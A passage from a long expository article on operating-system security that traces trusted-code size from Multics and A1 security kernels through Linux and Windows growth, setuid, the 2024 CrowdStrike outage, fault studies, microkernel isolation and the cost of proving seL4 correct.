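Honeywell continued to sell Multics with the security labels but without the new structure, and Multics received a B2 rating in 1985. A B3 rating would have required moving the functions unrelated to security out of the supervisor, as the project had planned. In 1984 the evaluators had spent one to two person-years looking for flaws. One of them, who knew the design well, had been confident that they would find nothing serious. They confirmed 70 flaws, about a quarter of them exploitable, and five would have let any logged-in user take over the system.

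Most of these flaws were simple programming errors, and none was a design mistake. The five worst were easy to fix once found. The argument for a small TCB implies that a supervisor of this size will contain such errors, but there is no rebuilt Multics to compare it with, so nobody knows how many of the five a smaller kernel would have avoided. The manufacturer cancelled Multics in June 1986.

### Running existing software on a new kernel

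The alternative to rebuilding a commercial system is to leave most of it outside the trusted part. In *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* (1980), Walker explained how the Department of Defense, where he worked, hoped to do this. The kernel is itself a primitive operating system. An untrusted program called an emulator runs on top of it, accepts the same calls as a system such as Unix, and translates them into kernel calls. Existing applications can run unchanged to the extent that the emulator behaves like the original system. The kernel still checks every access if the emulator has a bug.

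A virtual machine monitor applies the same idea one layer down. It makes one computer behave like several, each able to run a complete operating system.

| Kernel | Machine | Software it was to support | Evaluation class | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Secure Unix | PDP-11 | Unix | | Prototype that helped to inspire KSOS |
| KSOS | PDP-11/70 | Unix | Expected to reach A1 | Used for the ACCAT Guard |
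| KVM/370 | IBM System/370 | Virtual machines, as in IBM's VM/370 | Expected to reach A1 | Demonstrated in October 1979 |
| SCOMP | Honeywell Level 6 with extra protection hardware | Its own operating system, STOP | Evaluated against A1 | Sold commercially |
| GEMSOS | Intel x86 | Security management for private networks | A1 | In service |
| VAX security kernel | VAX with modified microcode | VMS and ULTRIX-32 | Designed for A1 | Cancelled |

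The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) began its security kernel work with a virtual machine monitor in 1974 and turned to Unix in 1976, when MITRE also started a prototype. The UCLA kernel enforced whatever protection data was recorded for each object, so the software that set this data was also part of the TCB. The success of the two prototypes led the Department of Defense to commission a production version, the Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS). Ford Aerospace and TRW each produced a design, and in May 1978 Ford won the contract to build KSOS.

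All three ran on the PDP-11, a minicomputer whose devices could write directly to memory without any check. The device drivers therefore had to be in the kernel, even though the designers wanted to keep it small.

SCOMP, Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor, began in 1975 as a secure communications front end for Multics. Honeywell added a Security Protection Module to its Level 6 minicomputer, which supplied the descriptors that determined which memory each program could use. Walker noted that nobody had to trust the device drivers, because the hardware checked the devices' memory accesses in the same way. The kernel, written in Pascal, was only part of the TCB. According to Van Vleck, the operating system also used 23 processes to provide trusted functions.

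SCOMP's developers wrote a formal specification of the system's top-level functions and verified that the specification met the military security rules. According to *Analysis of a kernel verification*, a paper from the time of the government's evaluation, SCOMP was the first commercially available operating system with a formal verification and the first that evaluators judged against A1's requirements for formal design. A1 did not require a proof of the code.

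KVM/370, which the System Development Corporation began in 1976, was a version of IBM's virtual machine system with a security kernel. Marv Schaefer, who helped write the Orange Book, recalled in Van Vleck's history that he and his colleagues had KVM/370 and KSOS in mind as examples of A1. The evaluators took so long to agree with them about KSOS that Schaefer had to intervene.

Karger and Schell describe GEMSOS as a commercial kernel with an A1 certificate and report that it was used successfully on the open internet. Schell helped design GEMSOS, so he had a stake in this judgement. Like Multics, GEMSOS uses memory segments whose boundaries are checked by hardware. Intel's x86 processors had long provided such segments, but few other operating systems used them.

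The kernels for Unix indicate that engineers could write a kernel of only a few thousand lines, and GEMSOS shows that a kernel could pass the most demanding evaluation. But Karger and Schell cite GEMSOS for a narrow task, managing the security of private networks, and the Unix kernels offered much less than Multics did. These examples are not evidence that a kernel could provide everything a commercial customer expected and still stay small.

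Digital Equipment Corporation came closest to a test. In *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, Karger, Zurko and colleagues describe a virtual machine monitor they designed for the company's VAX computers. It was meant to meet A1 while keeping the standard interfaces and applications of two commercial operating systems, VMS and ULTRIX-32. It could run several virtual machines at once on one VAX, isolated from each other except for controlled sharing.

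The hardware made this difficult. Such a monitor has to take control whenever an operating system inside a virtual machine tries to inspect or change the real machine's protection settings. Several VAX instructions could do this without passing control to the monitor, so Digital had to change the microcode, the built-in program that carries out a processor's instructions. The VAX also had four levels of privilege, and the kernel needed the highest. Software and microcode together had to map each virtual machine's four levels onto the remaining three.

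This design kept most VMS features out of the kernel, but the kernel could not protect two people using the same copy of VMS from each other. They still depended on VMS for that. Karger, who had helped design the system, and Schell nevertheless consider the project a demonstration that a full-featured commercial system can run on an A1-style kernel with good compatibility. Digital cancelled the project before customers could spend years asking for new devices and functions, so it doesn't show whether the kernel would have stayed small under the kind of pressure that enlarged the Multics supervisor.

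## How much trusted code Unix, Linux and Windows contain, and how it got there

The systems that most customers bought grew without any such limit. Linux's source code passed 41 million lines in 2026, about a thousand times the 38,000 that the Multics team had hoped to reach. But any one computer leaves much of that code unused, so its owner trusts far fewer than 41 million lines.

### How to count trusted code

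The simplest way to measure a kernel's size is to count every line in its source tree, the files from which developers build it. Linux's tree contains drivers for every device the project supports, code for many kinds of processor, documentation and test programs. A narrower count includes only the code compiled into a particular kernel, and the narrowest includes only the code that an attacker can cause to run.

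In *Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring*, Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues measured the kernel of Ubuntu 12.04, a 2012 release of a popular Linux distribution (the kernel packaged with other software, ready to install). They mapped the kernel's 230,916 functions and the roughly one million calls among them, and marked the functions that an ordinary program can call directly. They then removed the functions that require administrator privileges and the drivers for hardware the machine did not have, and followed the calls from the marked functions through the rest. An attacker with an ordinary account can exploit most kinds of flaw only in the functions that this search reaches.

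They also built a smaller kernel for one web server. For about 15 minutes, they recorded which kernel functions ran while the server started up and handled requests. A program then searched for a configuration that included those functions and little else.

| What the count includes (Linux in early 2012) | Lines |
|---|---|
| The whole source tree | About 15 million |
| Code that Ubuntu compiled, including drivers the kernel can load later | 6.08 million |
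| Code that an attacker with an ordinary account can reach | 2.40 million |
| Code compiled for the web server's own kernel | 0.90 million |
| Code that the same attacker can reach in that kernel | 0.43 million |

3DTested's *Linux Kernel Grows Past 15 Million Lines of Code* gives the 15 million figure for version 3.3, the successor to the version in Ubuntu. That count includes comments and blank lines, which explain part of the gap between the first two rows.

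Of these figures, 6.08 million lines is the closest to the size of the TCB's kernel part on an Ubuntu machine as delivered, because the kernel may load any of the compiled drivers when someone plugs in a device, and a faulty driver can then overwrite anything in memory. The 2.40 million lines are the attack surface, where an attacker with an ordinary account can look for a flaw. Code outside the attack surface can still crash the machine, and a trap door hidden there by one of the code's authors can work without being reached from an ordinary account.

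Lower figures usually describe the code that one machine uses. In *Linux Kernel Security Demystified*, Kroah-Hartman (2023), one of the kernel's leading maintainers, put this at 5 to 10% of the 36.78 million lines in Linux 6.5, or 1.8 to 3.7 million. In *Linus Torvalds & Greg Kroah-Hartman at Kubecon China 2024*, Borrelli (2024) reported similar estimates from a conference of about 1.5 million lines for a server, 2 million for a laptop and 4 million for a phone. These are speakers' round numbers, and neither source explains how they were calculated.

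The choice of method therefore changes the answer by a factor of 35, but Linux fails the 1972 requirement whichever method is used. Even the web server's kernel had about a hundred times as many lines as seL4, the microkernel that researchers proved correct.

These counts leave out trusted code that runs outside the kernel. The TCB also includes programs with full administrative privileges and firmware, the software that manufacturers build into hardware. A PC's firmware starts before the operating system, and part of it remains active in a processor mode with access to the kernel's memory. Many Intel computers also contain a Management Engine, a small separate processor with its own operating system. Drivers load further firmware into graphics cards and network adapters, and the Linux project keeps those files outside the kernel's source tree. Manufacturers publish little of this software's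 source code, so a computer's owner usually cannot count it.

### From 11,000 lines to 41 million

In 1978 Ken Thompson, who created Unix with Dennis Ritchie, described its kernel as about 10,000 lines of C and 1,000 lines of assembly language. Judging by length alone, someone could plausibly have analyzed all of it. Linux, which Linus Torvalds began in 1991 as a new kernel with Unix's interfaces, was about the same size at first.

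The Linux figures below cover the whole source tree. The figures up to 2012 come from 3DTested, and the 2015 figure comes from Leemhuis's *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*. Biggs and colleagues cited the 2018 figure, Kroah-Hartman gave the 2023 figure, and the latest comes from Phoronix's *Linux 7.4 Merge Window Saw Nearly 20k Commits*.

| Year | Kernel | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Unix | 11,000 |
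| 1991 | Linux, first release | 10,000 |
| 1994 | Linux 1.0 | 176,250 |
| 2001 | Linux 2.4 | 2.4 million |
| 2012 | Linux 3.3 | 15 million |
| 2015 | Linux, middle of the year | 20 million |
| 2018 | Linux | 26 million |
| 2023 | Linux 6.5 | 36.8 million |
| 2026 | Linux 7.3 | 41.0 million |

Differences of a million or two in the later rows mean little, because people used different counting tools. *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* reports totals from 40.4 to 43.2 million from four tools run on the same copy of an early test version of Linux 7.2. The lowest came from a tool that misses about two million lines of hardware descriptions, and the highest included every file. Headline figures can be even less reliable. IlSoftware.it's *Linux 7.2 supera 43 milioni di righe* relayed a total of 43.9 million for Linux 7.2, supposedly from the same tool that gave 40.4 million in the first article.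 Without comments and blank lines, Linux 7.3 has 31.0 million lines.

The kernel is still growing. Phoronix counted 41.6 million lines in the tree for Linux 7.4 just before its first test version, after a record number of changes. Torvalds attributes much of this activity to AI tools, according to Linux Magazine's *Linux 7.4 is "Much Healthier" Thanks to AI*. For Linux 7.1, developers removed 138,000 lines of support for ISDN telephone lines, amateur radio and other old network hardware, but SoylentNews reports that the tree still grew by 259,000 lines overall.

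More than half of Linux is drivers. The largest, for AMD's graphics processors, has about 6.35 million lines, many of them automatically generated definitions of the hardware's registers. Like the table of constants mentioned earlier, these definitions are easier to review than tangled code, and a reviewer can check them against AMD's own data. But the driver also contains plenty of ordinary code, and all of it runs in kernel mode.

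There are no figures of this quality for Windows, because Microsoft doesn't publish the source. Biggs and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a recent Windows kernel was "said to be" 60 to 65 million lines, but they relied on a single source from 2016, and the figure may include code outside the kernel. highload.tech's *Скільки рядків коду в Linux*, an article from April 2026, gives about 100 million for Windows 11, against 10 to 15 million for Windows 95, but names no source. Its Windows 11 figure covers the whole product, including the desktop and online services, and much of that code runs in user mode. Outsiders could at least measure the machine code that Microsoft ships. *KASR* (2018) proposes measuring executable instructions because counting source lines requires the source. The result wouldn't be directly comparable with Linux's line counts.

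### Root and setuid programs

Unix has had an account called root from the beginning, and root passes nearly all of the kernel's permission checks. The kernel identifies each user by a number, and root is user number 0. A program running as root can read every file and can normally change the kernel, so every such program has to be trusted as much as the kernel.

Ordinary users sometimes need a little of this power. Changing a password, for example, means altering a file that only root may write. Ritchie's solution was to let a program file carry a mark called set-user-ID, or setuid. A marked program runs with the powers of the file's owner rather than those of the user who started it. The password program belongs to root and carries the mark, so it can update the file. It is supposed to change only the user's own entry, but the kernel can't enforce this because the program runs as root.

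A setuid program owned by root is a trusted process with the broadest possible permissions, the opposite of the specific services Rushby proposed. Such programs were also easy to add, and over the years suppliers used root's powers for mail, printing, networking and much else. One such program, sudo, lets selected users run commands as root. In 2021 the security company Qualys revealed a memory error that had been in sudo for almost ten years. Any user with an account could exploit it to become root, even if the administrator had not authorised them to use sudo.

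Linux later divided root's powers into separate capabilities, such as permission to change network settings, so that a program can hold one without the rest. This reduces the damage that many programs can do, but it doesn't help with the strongest capabilities. For example, a program with permission to load code into the kernel can give itself every other power. Windows has an account similar to root, called SYSTEM, under which many background services run.

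### Drivers, file systems and networking in the kernel

A new device needs a new driver, which on a monolithic kernel normally runs in kernel mode. Loadable modules made drivers easier to add. A module is a piece of kernel code that the system can load while it is running, so a distributor can supply thousands of drivers without keeping them all in memory or making users rebuild the kernel. However, a loaded module isn't isolated and has the same powers as the rest of the kernel.

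Linux also loads some modules on demand. If an ordinary program requests an unusual type of network connection, the kernel may load the matching module. In 2010, researchers found a flaw in one such feature, reliable datagram sockets, which few people used. The code failed to check memory addresses it received from programs, so an attacker could take over the machine. Ubuntu's standard kernel included this feature whether or not the owner needed it. Kurmus and colleagues confirmed that their tailored kernels left it out.

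Tailoring the kernel to a web server removed only 8% of the source files for memory management, but 95% of the driver files, 87% of the networking files, 86% of the file system files and all the sound code. Most of the removed files support hardware, network protocols and disk formats that other customers use. The tailored kernel handled requests about as fast as the standard one.

Owners could tailor their kernels in this way, but few do. Linux had more than 11,000 configuration options at the time, and someone would have to repeat the work for every update. The tailored kernel would also lack any feature that nobody used during the recording, even if somebody needed it later. Distributors can't do the tailoring for them, because they have to supply one kernel to customers whose needs they don't know, so they switch on nearly everything.

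File systems and network protocols are in the kernel mainly for speed. When an application reads a file on Linux, the processor switches into kernel mode, runs the file system's code and switches back. If the file system were an isolated process, the request and the reply would each have to pass through the kernel. Keeping this code in the kernel is also convenient, because kernel programmers can call each other's functions directly and share data structures. The Multics team had found that such sharing makes modules depend on each other, and the larger a kernel gets, the more work it takes to separate them.

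### Windows NT 4.0 moves graphics into the kernel

Microsoft first released Windows NT in 1993 with most of its graphics software outside the kernel. An isolated process managed the windows and did the drawing, so an application had to send that process a request to draw a line. This protected the kernel from errors in a large, complicated body of code, but constant switching between processes made graphics slow and used extra memory.

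In 1996, with Windows NT 4.0, Microsoft moved the window manager, the main graphics library, and the display and printer drivers into kernel mode. It defended the change on the grounds that Windows already stopped working if the graphics process failed. This is a fair argument about availability, because that process was already in the TCB. The process also ran under the SYSTEM account, so an attacker who controlled it could already do great harm.

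Microsoft could have reduced the graphics code's privileges while it ran in its own process, but not once it was in the kernel. The code also read fonts, including those embedded in documents. In 2011 attackers sent their victims Word files with a malformed font, which let them run instructions in the Windows kernel and install a spying program called Duqu. Microsoft later moved font reading into a restricted user-mode process, and also moved printer drivers back out of the kernel. Speed was a good reason to move the most frequently used drawing operations into the kernel in 1996, but a much weaker one to move code that reads complicated files from untrusted sources.

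### How security features add trusted code

Security features can also enlarge the TCB. SELinux, which the US National Security Agency developed, adds mandatory access rules to Linux, much as Honeywell added military labels to Multics. Karger and Schell compared SELinux with Multics in 2002. The privileged supervisor of Multics in 1973 had about 628K bytes of program code and fixed data, which people then considered very large. The SELinux module and its example policy took up an estimated 1,767K bytes, 2.8 times as much, not counting the Linux kernel.

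Karger and Schell themselves call these numbers "quite inexact". The two systems ran on different machines and did different jobs. An SELinux policy also consists largely of rules, which are easier to inspect than the same amount of program code. The rules still belong to the TCB, because one mistaken line can allow access the owner meant to forbid. The comparison is a reasonable warning about complexity, but it cannot show that SELinux makes Linux less secure.

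Third-party security products add another kind of trusted code. Antivirus programs and their successors watch for suspicious activity and try to stop it, and on Windows they have traditionally done so from kernel mode. Sophos, which supplies such products, says in *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change* (2024) that kernel drivers let a product observe activity almost as it happens and block an action before it takes effect. The drivers also help the product keep working when an attacker has compromised part of the operating system, and they don't slow the machine too much. Sophos had five such drivers at the time.

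CrowdStrike, another security company, had a driver that also interpreted data files describing new patterns of attack. The company could send these files several times a day without changing the driver. On 19 July 2024 it released one that made the driver check 21 values against attack criteria, but the calling code supplied only 20, so the driver tried to read past the end of the supplied values. Because the driver ran in kernel mode, the error crashed Windows itself instead of a single application. The driver loaded early in startup, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

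CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines already crashing could not reliably download the fix, and administrators had to repair many by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026). This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that provided critical services.

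No attacker was involved, and the outage would not count as a failure under a policy that covers only secrecy. If the policy includes availability, the driver and each of its data files were in the TCB of every machine that ran the driver. Counting the driver's lines of code would have left out the data files, which changed far more often than the driver.

Microsoft met the main security suppliers in September 2024 to look for an alternative. TechRadar's *Microsoft wants to avoid another disastrous global outage* reported that by June 2025 Microsoft was preparing a private trial of a new interface and adding recovery tools to Windows. Microsoft made the interface, the Windows Endpoint Security Platform, generally available for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. A security product can now run in user mode, where Windows notifies it of activity and, in supported cases, blocks that activity at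 the product's request.

IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* lists what the first version covers, which is files, processes, the registry (Windows' database of settings) and the system's internal objects. The list does not include network traffic. The move out of the kernel has only begun. Microsoft has published a timetable for products from eight suppliers, but suppliers may keep using kernel drivers, and not all will give them up immediately.

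A security product that moves out of the kernel is still trusted in some respects, because it can apply a wrong rule and block legitimate work, or fail to notice an attack. If it crashes, though, Windows should keep running, and Windows can recover if the product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup. Microsoft's code for intercepting activity stays in the kernel, but Microsoft maintains it for everyone, which is an improvement on each security company installing its own.

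### Why suppliers and customers accepted large kernels

People buy an operating system to run their applications on their hardware. Since 2007, Linux developers have promised not to break existing applications on purpose. This lets a company install a new kernel without replacing its other software, but it also makes an interface hard to remove while any program still uses it. Hardware support matters just as much, because a smaller kernel is no use to a customer if it doesn't work with their network adapter. This approach has succeeded in the market. By 2017, Linux dominated cloud computing, mobile devices, embedded systems and supercomputers, according to the *2017 Linux Kernel Development Report* (Corbet and Kroah-Hartman, 2017).

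Compatibility and hardware support are reasons for having all this code, but the main argument for running it in kernel mode was speed. A request to a service inside a monolithic kernel needs two switches between user and kernel mode. With a microkernel it needs four, and the processor also has to switch from one process to another and back. This made microkernels noticeably slow in the 1980s. IBM reportedly lost $2 billion on one microkernel system, Workplace OS.

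Biggs and colleagues reply that the problem was in the early designs. L4, a microkernel from 1993, made message passing much faster, and a request and its reply now typically take 500 to 800 processor cycles, a fraction of a microsecond. That is small compared with the work most services do. Heiser, one of the three, has long worked on L4-family kernels and has an interest in the comparison, but others can measure the cycle counts.

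L4 kernels grew only from 6,000 to 9,000 lines of code in 20 years, which suggests that a small kernel can stay small in use if new functions go into separate processes. But when L4 appeared, Unix and Windows already had drivers and applications that depended on their existing designs. Replacing those designs would have cost suppliers a great deal, for a benefit that customers could not easily see.

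Suppliers of large kernels rely on rapid repair instead of complete analysis. Kroah-Hartman describes the Linux policy as fixing known bugs as soon as possible and getting the fixes to users quickly. If a fix introduces a new problem, the developers fix that when someone finds it. They don't try to separate security fixes from others. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and this is often not evident when the bug is fixed, so users should install all the changes. This is close to the practice that Anderson criticised in 1972, because nobody knows how many flaws remain after each repair. But a business that can tolerate an occasional break-in may benefit more from having known flaws fixed within days than from a proof about a system that doesn't run its software.

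Suppliers also add layers of defence, so that one flaw is less likely to give an attacker control of the machine. A web browser, for example, runs a web page's code in a restricted process, and an attacker who takes over that process still needs a second flaw to control the machine. That second flaw is often in the kernel, on which many of the other layers depend. Microsoft has therefore put a small, isolated kernel beside the main Windows kernel to guard some of the system's secrets.

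Rapid repair is becoming harder to sustain. CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of security flaws, and the Linux project has assigned its own since February 2024. *Sharp increase* (2026) reports that versions in the 6.x series fixed an average of about 500 flaws with CVE numbers. Linux 7.2 fixed about 1,500, and by September 2026 the figure was approaching 2,000. The project gives a number to almost any fix that might affect security. Many of these fixes are to code that a given machine never runs, but the machine's owner still has to work out which ones matter or install them all.

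When customers install every update immediately, a faulty one can reach millions of machines before anyone notices, as happened with CrowdStrike. Suppliers can limit the damage by updating a few machines first and checking whether they fail. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published update to find the flaw it fixes, and exploit that flaw on machines that don't have the update yet.

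## What bug records and proof projects show about size

Developers could make up for a kernel's size by removing faults at least as fast as new code introduces them. Researchers have measured whether Linux's developers do this for some kinds of fault.

Estimates of fault density for software in general vary widely. Biggs and colleagues cite two of them. Hatton (1997) put the average at 6 faults per 1,000 lines and the best case at 0.5 to 1, while Mohagheghi and colleagues (2004) put the density at 1 to 3. At these densities, 26 million lines would contain between 13,000 and 156,000 faults. The simple formula for expected faults also depends on density staying the same as a program grows, and these estimates don't show whether it does.

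### What automatic checkers found in Linux

For *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (2001), Chou, Yang and colleagues used an extended compiler to look for faults in 21 versions of Linux spanning seven years. Each of their twelve checkers tested one rule of kernel programming. For example, code that holds a spinlock, which makes other processors wait, must not call a function that might pause, because the machine can then freeze. Another rule is that the kernel must check any number it receives from a user's program before using it as a position in a table. The unchecked length in the sound-card driver was a similar mistake.

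The checkers found 1,025 faults. The researchers inspected 602 of them by hand and accepted the other 423 because they came from checkers that rarely gave false alarms. To compare parts of the kernel fairly, they divided the number of faults of each kind by the number of places where a programmer could have made that mistake.

The rate of some kinds of fault was three to seven times as high in drivers as in the rest of the kernel. Chou and colleagues suggested that people who write drivers often know the device better than the kernel, so they misuse the kernel's interfaces. They also suggested that drivers get less testing, because only a few sites may own a given device, while everyone runs the core of the kernel. A microkernel would therefore take some of the most fault-prone code out of kernel mode.

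Within the kernel, too, most checkers found higher fault rates in long functions than in short ones. For the fault of pausing at the wrong moment, the rate was about six times as high. But fault rates do not depend on size alone. OpenBSD, another free Unix-like system, had higher rates than Linux on all four checkers the researchers used to compare them.

Between the release of version 1.0 and 2001, the Linux code grew more than 17-fold and the number of these faults rose more than 33-fold, which looked as bad as the doctrine would predict. Palix, Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *Faults in Linux 2.6*, checked whether this had continued. The original checkers were not public, so they wrote their own versions of ten of them and tried these on the last version of Linux that Chou and colleagues had studied. They found 569 faults, fewer than the earlier study had, but in roughly the same places.

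They then examined every version from 2.6.0, released in December 2003, to 3.0, released in July 2011. The code grew by 160%, but the number of faults rose by only 12.5%, so the number of faults per line fell by 57%. Developers were adding faults faster than before, but in many versions they removed more than they added. Drivers had improved so much that their fault rate was about average, and the code for particular kinds of processor now had a higher rate.

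These results count against the simplest version of the argument, in which faults increase in proportion to the amount of code. By 2011 there were fewer than 90 of these faults per million lines. That is far below the general estimates, mainly because the checkers recognised only about a dozen kinds of mistake. They also did not examine a kernel's overall design, which could get worse even as these faults became rarer.

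After more than seven years of repairs, Linux contained slightly more of the faults studied than at the start, and the average fault survived two and a half to three years. The bug records therefore don't show that repair can replace complete analysis. Kinds of fault likely to cause visible trouble disappeared sooner, some after about a year. The other kinds are most useful to an attacker, because nobody has a reason to look for a flaw that never disturbs ordinary users.

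AI systems have since extended the search to flaws that are hard to describe in a fixed rule. In 2025 and 2026 they found previously unknown flaws in Linux and other mature kernels, including some that years of expert review and automated testing had missed. These discoveries probably account for part of the recent rise in security fixes per Linux version, but the kernel is also changing faster.

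Each such discovery shows that earlier records were incomplete. It also lets developers fix the flaw, so a large kernel could become much safer if AI tools eventually found most of its flaws. But Anderson's objection to hired attackers still applies, because a tool that stops finding flaws may only have reached its limits. Attackers can also use the same tools, and developers keep adding new code.

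### Would a microkernel have stopped the worst flaws in Linux?

The number of faults matters less if most of them can do little damage. Biggs and colleagues tried to measure how much the damage would be limited if Linux's functions ran as isolated processes on seL4. They took all 115 Linux flaws that the public catalogue rated critical (at least 9.0 out of 10 for severity) as of late 2017, and assessed what an attacker could have achieved with each one under that design.

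The potential victim was an imaginary, bug-free application that needed the network, disk storage and the screen, and took precautions such as encrypting and signing the data it sent. Two of the three researchers rated each flaw independently, and the third decided when they disagreed. They assumed the worst effect that each flaw's description allowed. Three descriptions were too vague to rate, which left 112 flaws.

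| Effect of the new structure on the application | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any microkernel eliminates the danger | 33 | 29% |
| Only a formally verified microkernel eliminates it | 12 | 11% |
| The attacker can only stop a service from working | 19 | 17% |
| The attacker can still read or change some data | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

One flaw in the first group was in a driver for wireless USB devices. A subtraction could produce a negative number, which the driver treated as an enormous length. An attacker could therefore overwrite the kernel's memory by sending a message over Wi-Fi. As an isolated process, the driver could have communicated with the Wi-Fi service, programs that used the device, and little else. The imaginary application did not use the driver, so it would have been safe.

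The second group consists of flaws in work that every kernel has to do. On some Nexus phones, for example, Linux mishandled memory pages that programs should have been able to run but not read, and a malicious application could use this to take over the kernel. A microkernel also manages memory pages, so its programmers could have made the same mistake, although the proof of seL4 rules it out in that kernel.

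Together these two groups make up 40% of the flaws. Most of the 43 flaws in the fourth group gave the attacker control of the graphics processor, according to *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (2018), Heiser's summary of the study. Biggs and colleagues admit that deceiving users with a false display may often be difficult in practice, so they may have judged these flaws too harshly.

The paper also reports that 96% of the flaws would no longer have been critical. This follows largely from how the comparison was set up, because a critical flaw typically gives the attacker the whole machine, and a flaw in an isolated service cannot do that if the isolation works. The 40% figure is more informative. Most of it comes from isolation, and the proof adds 11 percentage points, although the isolation also depends on the kernel being correct.

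The study has several weaknesses, and most of them favour microkernels:

- **The system did not exist.** Nobody had built a replacement for Linux on seL4 with all its functions. Real services might need more access to each other than the imaginary ones had. Heiser (2025), in *Why Change the Kernel When You Have seL4?*, still described his group's general-purpose system as a proof of concept in its "early days".
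- **The application was unusually careful.** Few existing programs take such precautions.
- **Microkernels could not lose.** The researchers started with flaws in Linux and asked which would go away. They did not count new flaws that programmers might introduce while writing the services or the connections between them.
- **The raters had a stake in the result.** Heiser leads the development of seL4, and the other two raters were his undergraduate students.

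The ratings also required judgement. Biggs and colleagues write that a flaw in a Linux file system would threaten only the application's availability, but their table of results also lists it as a threat to secrecy and integrity. Years later, a reader asked Heiser why they had rated two USB flaws so differently, and he replied that he could no longer easily reconstruct the details.

Biggs and colleagues give a statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points, the usual margin for 112 independent cases. But twelve flaws in the fourth group have almost consecutive catalogue numbers and identical ratings, which suggests that they came from one batch of similar errors. The cases were therefore not all independent, and the true uncertainty is larger. The study is good evidence that isolation would have limited many of the worst attacks on Linux, but its exact percentages deserve little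 weight.

Some direct evidence comes from a test described in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017). The mission computer of an unmanned Boeing helicopter ran seL4, with Linux confined to a virtual machine. Hired attackers were given full control of Linux but could not break out and interfere with the rest of the system. The same attackers had succeeded against earlier versions of the project's vehicles. As Klein and colleagues say, this doesn't prove that the system is secure, but it shows that the isolation works in practice.

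### What it took to prove seL4 correct

A small kernel without a proof of correctness can still have critical flaws. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, points out that such flaws have turned up in three commercial microkernels, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx. seL4 was the first kernel whose developers proved that its code does what its specification says.

The specification describes every effect of the kernel that a program can observe, including what happens when a request fails. The proof shows that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. This rules out whole classes of errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The developers wrote the proof, and a program called Isabelle checked each step.

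According to Heiser, the first proof took 11 person-years and about 200,000 lines to cover 8,500 lines of C, or roughly 24 lines of proof per line of code. Other accounts often give 20 person-years. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), Heiser explains that the larger figure includes building general libraries that other projects can reuse. He also says people wrote only about 165,000 of the lines, and software generated the rest.

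Klein and colleagues estimate that seL4 cost about five times as much as good ordinary engineering for embedded systems, but less than conventional certification to a high level of assurance. After the first proof, the developers also proved that the specification enforces integrity, confidentiality and availability, and that the machine code matches the C code. By 2026 the proofs had grown to well over a million lines.

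Other verified systems are no larger. Heiser collected figures for several of them, given here in thousands of lines:

| System | Code | Specification | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 |
| CertiKOS, another kernel | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 |
| SeKVM, the core of a virtual machine monitor | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 |
| Ironclad, a set of secure applications | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 |

Researchers often divide the length of a proof by the length of the code and treat a lower ratio as progress. Heiser objects that this ratio ignores what the proof establishes. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, one could prove only that the output has the right length and is in order, but a program that always returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would meet that specification. A complete specification must also require that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Proving this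 too lengthens the proof but not the program.

### Why effort may grow with the square of the specification

Heiser's figures suggest that a longer specification needs a disproportionately longer proof, but they cover too few systems to establish a rule. A large proof consists of thousands of lemmas, smaller results that build on each other. In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) analysed individual lemmas rather than whole systems. They used 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and two other large software projects.

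Within each project, the total number of lines needed to prove a lemma grew with the square of the number of different definitions involved in its statement. If a statement involved twice as many definitions, its proof was about four times as long.

Heiser offers an intuitive explanation. To prove that a property of the kernel's data always holds, someone has to consider each piece of data that matters and each piece of code that might change it. If the kernel has twice as much of both, there are four times as many combinations.

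To get from lemmas to the effort of a whole project, Klein and colleagues combined this result with two of their earlier findings on seL4. The specification for each kernel operation was proportional in length to its code, and effort was proportional to the length of the proof. Together these suggest that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, and therefore with the square of the code's size.

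Klein and colleagues caution that the three studies measured different things and that nobody has shown that the size of a lemma's statement corresponds to the length of a specification. They also note that the rate of growth varied greatly between projects, and that in most of them the relationship was much weaker unless the researchers ignored definitions that appeared in a statement but were not used in its proof. The researchers could identify these definitions exactly only because the proofs already existed, but someone estimating the cost of a new project would have to guess.

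A later study of about 200 collections of proofs, mostly from mathematics and computer science, found that only about 50 fit the rule well. Software verification was most prominent among the best fits, which somewhat supports using the rule for programs, but not for proofs in general.

### What a proof of Linux might cost

Linux had 26 million lines in 2018, about 3,060 times as many as seL4 had when its developers first verified it. If the effort of a proof is proportional to the amount of code, a proof of Linux would take 3,060 times the 11 person-years that seL4's took, or about 34,000 person-years. If effort grows with the square of the amount of code, it would take about 9.4 million times as much as seL4's, or about 103 million person-years. The table also gives estimates for the 0.9-million-line kernel that Kurmus and colleagues tailored to a web server.

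| How cost grows | Linux in 2018 | Web server's kernel |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to code | 34,000 person-years | 1,200 person-years |
| With the square of the code | 100 million person-years | 120,000 person-years |
| With the square, but only within independent modules of 500 lines | 2,000 person-years | 70 person-years |

The third row shows why modularity matters so much. If a system consists of k equal modules that can be verified separately, each takes 1/k² as much effort as verifying the system as a single piece, so all of them together take 1/k as much. With modules the size of seL4, the total is exactly the 34,000 person-years in the first row, and smaller modules reduce it further.

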